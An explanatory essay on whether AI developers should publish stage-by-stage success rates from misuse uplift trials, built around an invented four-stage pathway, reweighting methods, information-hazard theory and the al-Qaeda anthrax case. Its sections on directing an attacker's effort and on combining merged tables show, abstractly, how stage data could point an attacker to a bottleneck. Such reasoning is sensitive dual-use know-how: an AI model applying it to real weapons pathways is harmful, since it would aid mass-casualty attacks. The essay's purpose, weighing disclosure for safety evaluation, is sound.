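# Information hazards in stage-level results from AI misuse uplift trials

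## Stage-level results and why they can be hazardous

An uplift trial compares people who have access to an AI system with people who don't, on tasks relevant to misuse. AI developers and independent research groups run these trials to learn how much, if at all, a language model would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The tasks usually have several steps, so researchers can report either one overall figure or how often people succeeded at each step, with and without AI.

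Stage-level results are more useful than overall results for estimating how much AI would help real attackers, who differ in many ways from the volunteers in a trial. They could also help an attacker, because they show where AI help is decisive and which stages stay hard even with it. The field has no settled rule for how much of this detail to publish.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, or arms. The treatment arm may use the AI system. The control arm may not, but usually has other resources. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, describes control arms that keep basic internet access, and warns that AI features in ordinary search engines make such a control less clean. Random assignment leaves AI access as the only systematic difference between the arms. If participants follow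 the rules, a difference in results too large to be due to chance is therefore caused by that access.

The endpoint is the outcome that counts as success, and it is good practice to choose it before anyone looks at the data. It may be a finished piece of physical work or the grade experts give a written plan. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomized 153 novices in a laboratory and preregistered completion of a core sequence of tasks as the primary endpoint.

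Some designs have more than two arms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the AI system does the task alone, which would show whether the human contributes anything or only passes on the model's output. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that Amazon researchers developed with outside weapons specialists. It distinguishes between a model's effect on people who plan with it from the start and its effect on people who use it to revise a plan they already have.

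The word "uplift" implies that AI access improves performance, but it may also have no effect or make performance worse, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect". In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 16 practitioners with experience of uplift studies, call "uplift" a misnomer but keep it because policy discussions have settled on it.

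Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks that need similar skills. How well a stand-in predicts performance on the dangerous task is an open question in most cases. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are, and trusting a stand-in only after it has predicted performance on other tasks close to it. As an example, they suggest a threshold of an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the stand-in accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the other task. This is a modest threshold, because almost three quarters of the variation could still have other causes.

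### Stages and how to count success

A pathway is all the work an attacker would have to complete, and a stage is one step that must succeed for the whole pathway to succeed. Gupta and colleagues ask experts to score each element of a written attack plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and then to score the entire chain separately. Their score for a single element is an expert judgment about a plan, whereas the corresponding figure in a laboratory trial is the number of people who did the task.

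Practitioners have a statistical reason to measure by stage. If four people in a hundred finish a pathway, a comparison of finishers relies on very few cases and omits the progress of everyone who failed late in the process. Several experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended measuring sub-tasks to keep that information. One of them cautioned that researchers have to narrow a scenario to one pathway to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on that pathway does not rule it out on the others.

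A stage-level result is each trial arm's success rate at a single stage. There are two ways to compute this rate, and confusing them gives badly wrong answers.

Suppose 10,000 people attempt an invented pathway with four stages, A to D, without AI. At A, 80% succeed, leaving 8,000. Half of those succeed at B, leaving 4,000. A fifth of those succeed at C, leaving 800, and half of those complete D. The end-to-end success rate, the share of participants who complete every stage, is therefore 400 out of 10,000, or 4%.

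The rates 80%, 50%, 20% and 50% each refer to the people who reached the stage in question. Someone could describe the same events by counting everyone who started, and would then report 80%, 40%, 8% and 4%. Both descriptions are correct, but only the rates among those who reach a stage multiply to the end-to-end rate:

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.04

Multiplying the rates among all participants gives about 0.1% instead of 4%, because it counts a person who failed at A as a failure again at B, C and D. Dividing the share of all participants who pass C by the share who pass B gives the pass rate among those who reach C, which is 8% / 40% = 20%. A report that gives every stage in order as a share of all participants therefore reveals as much as one that gives the rates among those who reach each stage.

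In a real trial, the pass rate among participants who reach a stage can be misleading. Randomization makes the two arms comparable at the start, but it does not guarantee that the people who reach C in one arm resemble those who reach C in the other. AI may have helped some participants pass A and B who could not have done so alone. If those people are weaker at C, the pass rate there could stay flat even though AI helps at that stage. Counting everyone who entered the trial avoids this problem. Hong and colleagues do this in their main analysis, scoring as failures the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Their participants could also work on several tasks in parallel, within limits, so the overall success rate could not be found by simply multiplying the rates for each task. The invented pathway leaves out these complications by assuming that its stages follow one another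 and that everyone in an arm who reaches a stage has the same chance of passing it.

### What the overall figure hides

Now suppose another 10,000 people attempt the same pathway with AI, and the success rates among those who reach each stage are 90%, 80%, 20% and 60%. The product is 8.64%, so 864 people finish.

The uplift ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, for one stage or for the whole pathway. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio of this kind as the main measure for uplift studies. A value of 1.0 means no gain. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the system has given people an ability they lacked altogether. The ratio doesn't show the starting level, so a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5.

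| Stage | Success without AI, of those who reach it | Success with AI, of those who reach it | Uplift ratio | Share of all participants who pass, without AI | Share of all participants who pass, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 1.125 | 80% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 40% | 72% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 8% | 14.4% |
| D | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 4% | 8.64% |
| Whole pathway | 4% | 8.64% | 2.16 | | |

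The stage ratios also multiply: 1.125 × 1.6 × 1.0 × 1.2 = 2.16. A reader who sees only the 2.16 learns that AI roughly doubles the number of people who finish, but not which stages account for the increase.

Most of the overall uplift comes from stage B. If AI gave no help at stage B and the same help at the other stages, 5.4% of the AI group would finish, and the overall uplift ratio would fall from 2.16 to 1.35.

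The table also shows that C is a bottleneck, a stage whose low success rate holds down end-to-end success. Four out of five people who reach C fail there, with or without AI. Someone who found another way past C, for example by recruiting a person who already had the skill, would raise the AI-assisted success rate from 8.64% to 43.2%. Making B certain instead would raise it only to 10.8%.

A different table could produce the same total. If AI had no effect at A, B and D but raised success at C from 20% to 43.2%, end-to-end success would still rise from 4% to 8.64%, a ratio of 2.16. An attacker who saw the first table would use the model for B and look elsewhere for help with C, while one who saw the second would use the model for C. Neither attackers nor defenders deciding where to put safeguards can tell from the overall ratio which stages the model helps with.

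### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for the worry about such tables, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition therefore excludes trials that got their numbers wrong, which would raise other problems. Bostrom sorts these hazards by how the information is conveyed, and three of the types apply to uplift trials.

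A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can fill in. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent option, even if all the facts about it are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the best of countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points to a promising subset shortens the search.

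That argument undercuts the common defence that a fact is harmless because it is already in print somewhere. But Bostrom also notes that clumsy attempts to suppress a topic often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. The paper catalogues these harms without trying to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowing. Calling a table of stages an information hazard means that it carries a risk, but leaves open whether to publish it.

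The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* applies the vocabulary directly to this field. The forum, an association of AI developers, says that reports on evaluations, including uplift studies, could raise awareness of how to misuse AI and so increase the risk the evaluators were measuring. It also says that disclosure can build public trust in the results and let other researchers replicate and compare studies.

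### Instructions, answers and rates

A complete record of an uplift trial would contain three kinds of content, which differ considerably in what an attacker could do with them.

Task instructions describe what participants had to do and what materials they had. Even when the task is a benign stand-in for a dangerous one, detailed instructions could indicate which dangerous task the researchers had in mind and which skills they thought it needed. Model answers, the text that the AI system gave participants, might include working technical guidance or show how someone got past a model's safeguards. Both instructions and answers can be straightforward data hazards.

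The percentages in the table are success rates and contain no procedure. Someone who learns that 80% of people pass stage B with AI is no better at stage B than before. The table could still be classed as a data hazard because it is specific and numerical, but it seems to be mainly an attention hazard. If the stages were labelled with the names of real steps, an attacker could see from the rates which step to take to a model and which step needs some other solution. The table may also be partly an idea hazard, if it shows that untrained people can do something most readers had thought beyond them.

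Researchers can publish every rate without publishing the instructions or the answers. The dispute over stage-level results is only about the rates, so arguments about the danger of publishing a protocol or transcript are irrelevant to it.

### Why outsiders want the rates

Attackers do not sign up for experiments, so, as Paskov and colleagues report, researchers instead recruit students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real adversaries. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states that a representative group of participants is probably impossible to obtain, and recommends that researchers record individual demographics as fully as human-subjects rules allow. A trial's result can depend on who takes part. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example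 of AI assistance that greatly benefits novices but does nothing for experts. In that case, a finding from a sample made up mostly of novices would mislead anyone concerned with experts.

Transport analysis uses a trial run in one population to estimate an effect in another. The analyst starts with results broken down by covariates, which are recorded traits, such as prior training, that may change the effect of AI help. The analyst then reweights those results to match the second population.

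The invented pathway shows why stage-level results could matter to such an estimate. An attacker whose training already gives an 80% chance at B without AI, and who is otherwise like the participants, would finish 6.4% of the time unaided. If AI adds nothing to the training at B, the AI-assisted figure stays at 8.64% and the uplift ratio is 1.35, well below the 2.16 that the trial found. An analyst can make this correction with simple arithmetic from the table, but not from the total alone.

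Some want the full table published so that outsiders can check a developer's claims and estimate the risk from attackers unlike the participants. Others would withhold the stage rates, or coarsen them by merging stages or giving ranges, arguing that the public can judge the overall risk without being shown where AI helps. The Frontier Model Forum takes a middle position, graded access, in which trusted readers such as government agencies and selected researchers see detailed results and everyone else sees a summary. Much of the disagreement is about how much an attacker would learn from the rates and whether coarser results would still allow a usable transport analysis.

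Letters can stand in for real steps in both questions, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the stages are. A table that gave the real names of stages A, B, C and D would itself be the kind of publication in dispute.

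## The case for publishing results stage by stage

Supporters of publishing stage-level results argue that outsiders need the rates for each stage to estimate uplift for people unlike a trial's volunteers. They also argue that without these rates, the public has to rely on a developer's own account of how dangerous its model is.

### Reweighting a trial

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain the basic method with an imagined medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. An analyst wants to predict the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the analyst can average the age-specific results, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers in that age group.

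In an uplift trial, covariate groups such as "trained" and "untrained" take the place of age groups, and the result for each group is a product of stage rates:

Success(a) = Σₓ share(x) × p_A(a, x) × p_B(a, x) × p_C(a, x) × p_D(a, x)

Here *a* is the arm, with AI or without it, and *x* is a covariate group. Share(x) is the fraction of the target population (the attackers the analyst is worried about) in group *x*. Each *p* is the success rate at one stage among the members of group *x* in arm *a* who reach it. For each arm, the analyst multiplies the stage rates within each group, weights the product by the group's share, and adds up the results. Comparing the two totals gives the uplift in the target population. The analyst has to multiply before averaging, because averaging each stage over the whole population first gives a figure that is too low if the same people tend to do well at several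 stages.

Suppose the invented trial had also recruited people with the training described earlier, who pass B 80% of the time with or without AI and so finish 6.4% of the time unaided. If three quarters of a target population have this training, unaided success is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 6.4% = 5.8%. AI-assisted success is 8.64% with or without the training, so the uplift ratio for this population is 1.49, compared with 2.16 for the original participants, and the gain is 2.84 percentage points instead of 4.64.

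### What the formula assumes

The calculation requires two conditions that *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) describes as strong and untestable. The first is that people in the same covariate group have the same average outcome whether or not they were in the trial. For the formula above, this means that attackers with training for B do as well on average, at each stage and in each arm, as volunteers with the same training. The second condition, overlap, is that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of taking part. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. If practising lawyers differ from students in ways that matter to the task, reweighting the students' results cannot produce an estimate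 for lawyers.

In *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) list five conditions and expect random assignment of a well-defined treatment to satisfy three of them. One of those three includes the assumption that taking part in a trial does not itself change how people perform. That is doubtful here, because volunteers work under observation on a harmless task and have no reason to fear arrest.

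Applying the results to attackers is also difficult because no trial admits people who intend to do harm. Dahabreh and colleagues allow a trial's results to be applied to people who were not eligible for it, but only if the traits that made them ineligible do not affect the outcome after adjusting for the other covariates. An analyst therefore has to assume that intent does not affect success among people with the same training, resources and so on. This assumption could fail in either direction, since a determined attacker may persist longer than a paid volunteer but may also have to work in secret with worse equipment.

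The choice of covariates matters too. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the analyst knows people's language skills but not their ages. Language skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it tends to go with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same score may differ considerably in age, and reweighting by score gives the wrong answer. A biology degree could mislead in the same way if it usually comes with laboratory experience among volunteers but not among attackers. Skill with AI is another trait to record. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might do well on the same task after six months of learning to use it.

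Finally, the standard methods need covariate data from a sample of the target population, and nobody has a representative sample of attackers, so analysts have to assume what share of attackers belongs to each group. This rules out a single authoritative estimate, but if the rates were published, outsiders who disagree about who the likely attackers are could each enter their own shares and see how much the answer changes. *Generalizing causal inferences* similarly argues that once researchers have stated the conditions for generalizing a result, they can begin to calculate how much the result would change if a condition were false.

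None of this strictly requires stage rates, because the product of a group's stage rates is the group's end-to-end success rate. If attackers differ from the participants only in the mix of groups, an analyst can use just the end-to-end rate for each group and arm. Stage rates become necessary when the attacker, the pathway or the model differs from the trial at a particular stage.

### Four questions that need stage results

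In epidemiology, *Transporting stochastic direct and indirect effects to new populations* (2019) notes that transporting a total effect from one population to another may miss important differences between them, and that examining the intermediate mechanisms as well can help. In an uplift trial, the stages are the most obvious intermediate mechanisms to examine.

As before, getting past C by other means, such as hiring someone or buying its product ready-made, raises AI-assisted success to 43.2%. It also raises unaided success to 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 20%. The uplift ratio is still 2.16 because AI gave no help at C, but the gain rises from 4.64 to 23.2 percentage points, or from about 46 to 232 additional successes per 1,000 attackers.

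Skipping B instead lowers the gain to 2.8 percentage points and the ratio to 1.35, because success is then 8% without AI and 10.8% with it. A reader who has only the two totals, 4% and 8.64%, cannot tell whether an attacker with outside help would gain more or less from AI than the participants did.

Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a related case, in which two populations differ at a step between the treatment and the outcome. In their example, the treatment affects a biological marker, which in turn affects a disease. Weighting by the marker as if it were a fixed trait, like age, gives the wrong answer. The analyst needs the results at each level of the marker and data on how often people in the target population reach each level under treatment. The same holds for passing C, which AI might affect and which some attackers could arrange by other means.

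The skipped-stage calculation relies on the invented pathway's simplification that everyone in an arm has the same chance of succeeding at D. In a real trial, the few people who get past C may be the most capable, in which case their success rate at D would overstate the chances of someone who had bought a way past C. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends splitting the protocol into independent segments and letting participants attempt each one even if they failed the one before. The rate at D would then describe everyone in the arm.

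Stage rates can help an analyst account for a stage that the trial left out. Suppose the researchers had tested only A, B and C, and found that 8% of participants completed all three without AI and 14.4% with it. An analyst who knows that attackers must also complete D can multiply both figures by an estimate for D. This calculation needs only the totals, but the stage rates provide a basis for the estimate. If D requires much the same skills as B, the analyst might borrow B's rates of 50% and 80%, which gives overall success rates of 4% and 11.52%, a ratio of 2.88. If D is more like C, the borrowed rate is 20% in both arms, which gives 1.6% and 2.88%, a ratio of 1.8. Borrowing rates is a rough method, but without them the analyst would have to make up the figures for D.

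Trials go out of date quickly, and repeating them is expensive. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that testing another model at a reviewer's request requires a whole new group of participants. After their pilot, the Los Alamos researchers estimated that a study could take weeks or months and concluded that trials are not viable for every new release. They recommend running one or more large trials, possibly through a consortium, to identify exactly where uplift occurs, and then building automated tests of those points for later models.

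That plan depends on stage results. If tests suggest that a new model would raise assisted success at C from 20% to 30%, end-to-end success rises from 8.64% to 12.96%. The same ten-point improvement at B raises it only to 9.72%. Without the table, an analyst who hears that a new model is better at one kind of task cannot work out how much overall risk changes. Even with the table, the analyst needs evidence linking the model's score on an automated test to the success rate of a person using the model, because the two are not the same.

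Stage-level results can provide evidence of an effect even when too few people finish for the final results to do so. With 100 people in each arm of the invented trial, about four would finish without AI and about nine with it. A gap of five would arise by chance roughly one time in five even if AI had no effect. But at the end of stage B, 40 people in one arm and 72 in the other would still be going, and a difference that large would almost never arise by chance.

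Good trial design can mean that even fewer participants finish. The Los Alamos researchers want a protocol that very few people, or none, can complete without AI, because a task that most of the control arm can do leaves no room to detect uplift. With such a protocol, most of the information from a small trial is in the results for individual segments.

Stage rates from small trials are also imprecise, especially when divided by covariate group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With two arms and two equal covariate groups, each cell would have about 27 people. At the unaided rates in the invented pathway, 11 of those 27 would reach C and about two would pass it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to choose subgroups in advance, including by skill and experience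 with AI, and to recruit enough people to compare them. If a trial had not done this, its published table would look more informative than it was.

### Where safeguards would help most

Stage rates can also guide defence. A developer could train a model to refuse requests related to a particular stage, or limit help with that stage to vetted users. If the safeguard works completely and attackers have no substitute for the model, success at that stage falls back to the unaided rate.

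| Stage at which AI help is removed | End-to-end success with AI at the other stages | Share of the original 4.64-point gain removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.64% | 0% |
| A | 7.68% | 21% |
| B | 5.4% | 70% |
| C | 8.64% | 0% |
| D | 7.2% | 31% |

A safeguard at B would reduce end-to-end success more than safeguards at A and D together, which would leave it at 6.4%. A safeguard at C would not reduce it at all and would inconvenience legitimate users. Someone who knew only that C was the hardest stage might wrongly assume that it was the one to safeguard.

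However, C matters a great deal to anyone planning safeguards outside the model, such as controls on materials or services. A measure that lowered success at C from 20% to 10% would halve the number of attackers who finish, with or without AI. Lowering success at A by ten percentage points would reduce the overall success rate with AI only from 8.64% to 7.68%.

The developer that ran the trial already has the table and can do these calculations privately. The case for publishing therefore depends on who else might act on the table, including developers of competing models, suppliers, and the public bodies that decide which defences to fund. A safeguard at B in one model does little if a rival model still gives the same help. A fair objection is that the developer could share the table with these groups without publishing it.

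### Checking a claim of low uplift

Developers have an interest in reporting that their models are safe, and a single figure for overall uplift gives readers almost nothing to check. In the example above, with four finishers against nine in arms of 100 people, a developer could mislead readers by truthfully reporting that it had found no significant uplift in completion. The stage results would show that AI had greatly increased the number of people who got through B, and that the trial was too small to determine how this affected the number who finished.

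Smaller trials are even less likely to detect uplift by counting who finishes the whole pathway. In a comparison of uplift studies, Gupta and colleagues list a controlled laboratory study by the AI developer Anthropic with eight participants and no evidence of uplift. They list its methods of analysis as "None reported". If eight people, four in each arm, attempted the invented pathway, there would be a 59% chance that nobody in either arm finished, even though AI more than doubles the success rate.

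*STREAM (ChemBio)* criticizes developers for often leaving basic details of method out of their model reports. It cites a trial Anthropic ran on planning and acquiring biological weapons, and warns that such a test may have limited value if third parties cannot scrutinize how it was done. It also cites companies that misled the public about safety, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx. These cases show why outsiders might distrust a company's own safety figures, but they are not evidence that any AI developer has falsified a trial.

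Interviews that Paskov and colleagues held in July and August 2025 give some idea of how much goes unreported. They covered 16 uplift studies, seven of which dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Nine of the 16 were published and four were under review. The interviewees did not expect the other three to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. One interviewee said that model cards, the reports that developers release with their models, often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. The researchers approached 53 people, but despite several attempts, only one of those who agreed to talk worked for an AI company, so the account mostly lacks developers' own reasons for reporting so little.

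*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that a study whose methods and data outsiders cannot examine is "in effect, a black box". It proposes a four-level scale: disclosing what was done, sharing the materials, having an independent party verify them, and repeating the analysis or the study. A study that has been through more of these levels can support stronger causal claims. The paper cites research in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to the same number. If uplift studies are similar, a reported ratio deserves less trust than the direction of the effect.

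The Los Alamos pilot shows how detailed results help readers catch mistakes. The paper's text reports that one control participant succeeded in the first round and one more in the second, but gives the total as three out of five. Its table, which lists a pass or fail for each participant on each day, shows that two people completed all the tasks on their second attempt, but only one of them passed the final confirmatory test. A reader can find the source of the discrepancy in a minute or two, whereas nobody outside the laboratory would have known about it if the paper had given only the total.

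Most of the critics' complaints are about missing methods, though, and a developer could answer many of them without giving any stage rates, by stating how many people took part, how long they had, what the control arm could use and how it analysed the data. Paskov and colleagues report that their interviewees saw documentation as a question of how much detail to give to which audience, and they do not call for stage tables to be made public. With stage rates, readers could also check whether the stage results are consistent with the total and whether a bottleneck at one stage is hiding a large effect at another.

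### Expert guesses as a substitute

A critic might reply that risk modellers do not need trial data this detailed, because they could ask experts to estimate the success rate at each stage. Some judgment is unavoidable even with a full table of results, because an analyst still has to guess the mix of attackers, the success rates at any stage the trial left out, and how closely the volunteers resemble those attackers.

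Guessing the rate at every stage is riskier, because errors in the same direction compound. Suppose an expert overestimates each unaided rate in the invented pathway by a fifth, giving 96%, 60%, 24% and 60%. Each guess looks reasonable beside the true rates of 80%, 50%, 20% and 50%, but their product is 8.3% instead of 4%. The error is nearly as large as the effect of AI in the trial. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but a modeller with nothing to compare the guesses against could not tell whether the errors had compounded or cancelled. Measured rates also have errors, which can be large in a small trial, but a reader who knows the sample size can calculate roughly how large they are.

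Dahabreh and colleagues make a related complaint about medicine. Doctors and officials often decide informally whether a trial applies to their own patients, and nobody can evaluate how well such judgments guide decisions. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest that people prefer to leave these judgments informal because an explicit assumption invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Two experts who disagree about the risk from a model may disagree only about stage B, and a published rate for B would let them find this out.

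The objection may also undercut the secrecy it is used to defend. How well experts can forecast trial results is an empirical question, but if their forecasts are good enough for a risk model, they may also be good enough for an attacker who can consult an expert. In that case, withholding the table would offer little protection.

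## The case for withholding or merging stage results

Attackers and analysts could do the same calculations with a published table to find what would most change the chance of finishing. Analysts would use the result to decide where to put safeguards, and attackers would use it to decide where to rely on the model and where to spend money or recruit someone. Bostrom argues that in defensive planning generally, the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary.

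A developer that does not want to publish the success rate for every stage could merge some stages. In the invented pathway, merging A with B and C with D gives success rates of 40% and 10% without AI, and 72% and 12% with it. Readers can see that AI helps mainly in the first half and that the second half is hard, but they cannot tell whether C or D is the bottleneck.

The Frontier Model Forum starts from a similar presumption. Its proposed reporting tiers are precautionary: a result should circulate more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe. In *AI-Bio Workstream*, a description of its work on AI and biology, the Forum also promises to publish in this area only after careful review by domain experts. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, whereas critics of developers' safety claims would put it on whoever wants to withhold.

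### Directing an attacker's effort

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests several ways to judge how hazardous a piece of information is. Many harmful projects need several pieces, and each is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown. The pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous, because having them does the most to make the project easier. Information can also substitute for other resources, so an attacker short of money or equipment may gain most from information that makes up for the shortage.

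An attacker could use stage rates to identify the hard stages, even though the rates don't explain how to complete them. If a group using AI hired someone certain to succeed at stage C, its chance of finishing would be 43.2%, as calculated earlier, but hiring someone certain to succeed at stage A would make it only 9.6%. Without the table, the group could not run a trial with thousands of volunteers to find the hard stage, and might have to find it by failing at it, which costs money and risks arrest. The table is less useful to a group that could have guessed which stage was hard.

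The previous objection, that an attacker could ask an expert, applies only to attackers who have a willing expert. Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders can share easily discovered hazards widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because such attackers probably know them already. They add that publicizing even an easily discovered insight can be risky when the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, because many of them would never have reached it alone. Trials that recruit novices are mostly concerned with unsophisticated attackers, so the argument for withholding results is strongest for these trials.

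However, unsophisticated attackers are also the least able to act on what they learn. Lewis and colleagues point out that information hazardous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless in the hands of a would-be bioterrorist who lacks the means to use it. A novice who discovers which stage is the bottleneck may not have the money to hire help or know whom to ask.

### Encouraging people who expected to fail

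Some people who want to cause mass harm may never try because they think the task is hopeless. Suppose a group will attempt the invented pathway only if it expects at least a 20% chance of success. It will probably give up if it sees only the AI-assisted total of 8.64%, but it will go ahead if it sees the full table and can hire someone for stage C.

Accurate results can also discourage attackers. A group that guesses it has a 70% chance at each of four stages expects to finish 24% of the time, and would drop the plan on learning that the true overall rate is lower. This is a good argument for publishing the overall rate without the stage rates, which would show such a group a way round the main obstacle. However, the overall rate alone could encourage a group that had assumed its chance was one in a thousand, so withholding the stage rates removes only part of the hazard.

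There is some historical evidence that public warnings can draw attackers to a weapon. After the US-led campaign in Afghanistan began in 2001, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. They contained a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had learned of biological weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent public worries about how simple they were to produce. He and Atef started a weapons programme the following month.

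Lewis and colleagues treat the case as settled and write that US concern about bioterrorism prompted the programme. They add an older example, in which the Geneva protocols' public repudiation of biological weapons convinced Japan that Western powers thought them useful, and Japan then developed and used its own.

The message is good evidence of what one leader believed had caught his attention, but Pita and Gunaratna also report evidence that Western warnings may not have started al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced that interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The organization that al-Qaeda's leaders formalized in the early 1990s already included a committee on such weapons, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Western warnings may therefore have steered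 an existing ambition towards one kind of weapon, which would still be an attention hazard.

Attention gave al-Qaeda a reason to seek a weapon, but its programme failed. The budget was between $2,000 and $4,000, al-Zawahiri dismissed the first scientist in 2000, and attempts to recruit others with the right access were unsuccessful.

The al-Qaeda case is weaker evidence about stage tables specifically. The warnings that al-Zawahiri described were broad claims that the weapons were easy to make. A headline that AI doubles the number of people who can complete a pathway is more like those warnings than a table of success rates is. Anyone who cites the al-Qaeda message as a reason to withhold stage results should be nearly as worried about publishing alarming totals.

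Putting the table in a technical appendix would not keep it from a wider audience either. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discusses a laboratory's construction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The work was physically harmless, and its implications were clear to specialists. Most other people would have missed them, but news articles spelled them out in detail. If a developer published a stage table with real names in it, journalists could explain its implications in a sentence.

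But warnings also reach defenders. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Lewis and colleagues report that some people thought the paper should never have been published, while others thought it had helped the security field by showing that vaccines alone would not be enough, and so prompting work on smallpox drugs. A published table of stage results could likewise lead a supplier or health agency to protect a stage it had ignored. Supporters of withholding have to argue that the defenders who matter could learn this some other way, or that attackers would use it sooner than defenders would.

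### Combining tables that look harmless

A publisher who checks one table at a time can miss what several tables reveal together. Suppose two developers run trials of the invented pathway with similar participants, and each merges stage C with a neighbouring stage to hide C's result.

| Developer | Stages | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A and B merged | 40% | 72% |
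| First | C and D merged | 10% | 12% |
| Second | A | 80% | 90% |
| Second | B and C merged | 10% | 16% |
| Second | D | 50% | 60% |

Both developers meant to hide the rates for C, but a reader can calculate them by dividing the first developer's combined rates for C and D by the second developer's rates for D. This gives 10% / 50% = 20% without AI and 12% / 60% = 20% with it. A reader can do the same even when trials report only totals. If one trial covers A to C and reports 8% without AI and 14.4% with it, and another covers the whole pathway and reports 4% and 8.64%, dividing the second pair by the first gives the rates for D.

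Results from real trials would rarely combine so neatly, because the trials use different tasks, participants and models. Dividing one uncertain number by another also gives a result more uncertain than either. But an attacker may need only a rough idea of which stage is worst, and a pattern that recurs across several imperfect studies could provide it.

AI systems may make it easier to combine the tables. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems can lower the expertise that a weapons project needs by combining and interpreting complex information already on the internet. Someone who couldn't have found or compared the tables alone might ask a model to do it.

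Esvelt sees a tragedy of the commons in how scientists handle hazards that are already public. Each citation or link seems nearly harmless, but together they make dangerous details easy for everyone to find. He deliberately left the citations out of his own paragraph on the subject. A review article that collected stage results from many uplift trials would raise the same problem, even if every number in it had already been published.

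This argument implies that a developer cannot choose a safe way to merge stages without knowing what others have published and plan to publish. It also implies that if rivals have already released most of the pieces, a developer that withholds or merges its own results deprives outside analysts of useful data while doing little to hinder attackers.

### Publication is permanent

When it is unclear whether a table is dangerous, a developer has some reason to wait, because it can publish the table later but cannot take it back once it is published.

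The strength of the reason depends on how much benefit is lost by waiting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers could make real use of the invented table. Publishing it now brings defenders a benefit of 1 unit if attackers can't use it, and does net harm of L units if they can. Publishing now is worth 0.9 − 0.1L on average. Suppose instead that the developer waits a year, finds out for certain whether the table is dangerous, and publishes only if it is not. By then a newer model has replaced the one in the trial and the benefit has halved, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average. Waiting is better if L is more than 4.5.

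People who fear mass casualties will think L is far larger than that. Lewis and colleagues reason similarly that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a cause for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies the degree of hazard is very valuable. In the example above, waiting has value only because the developer learns something. A developer that withholds the table without studying how attackers might use it will face the same choice a year later, with less to gain from publishing.

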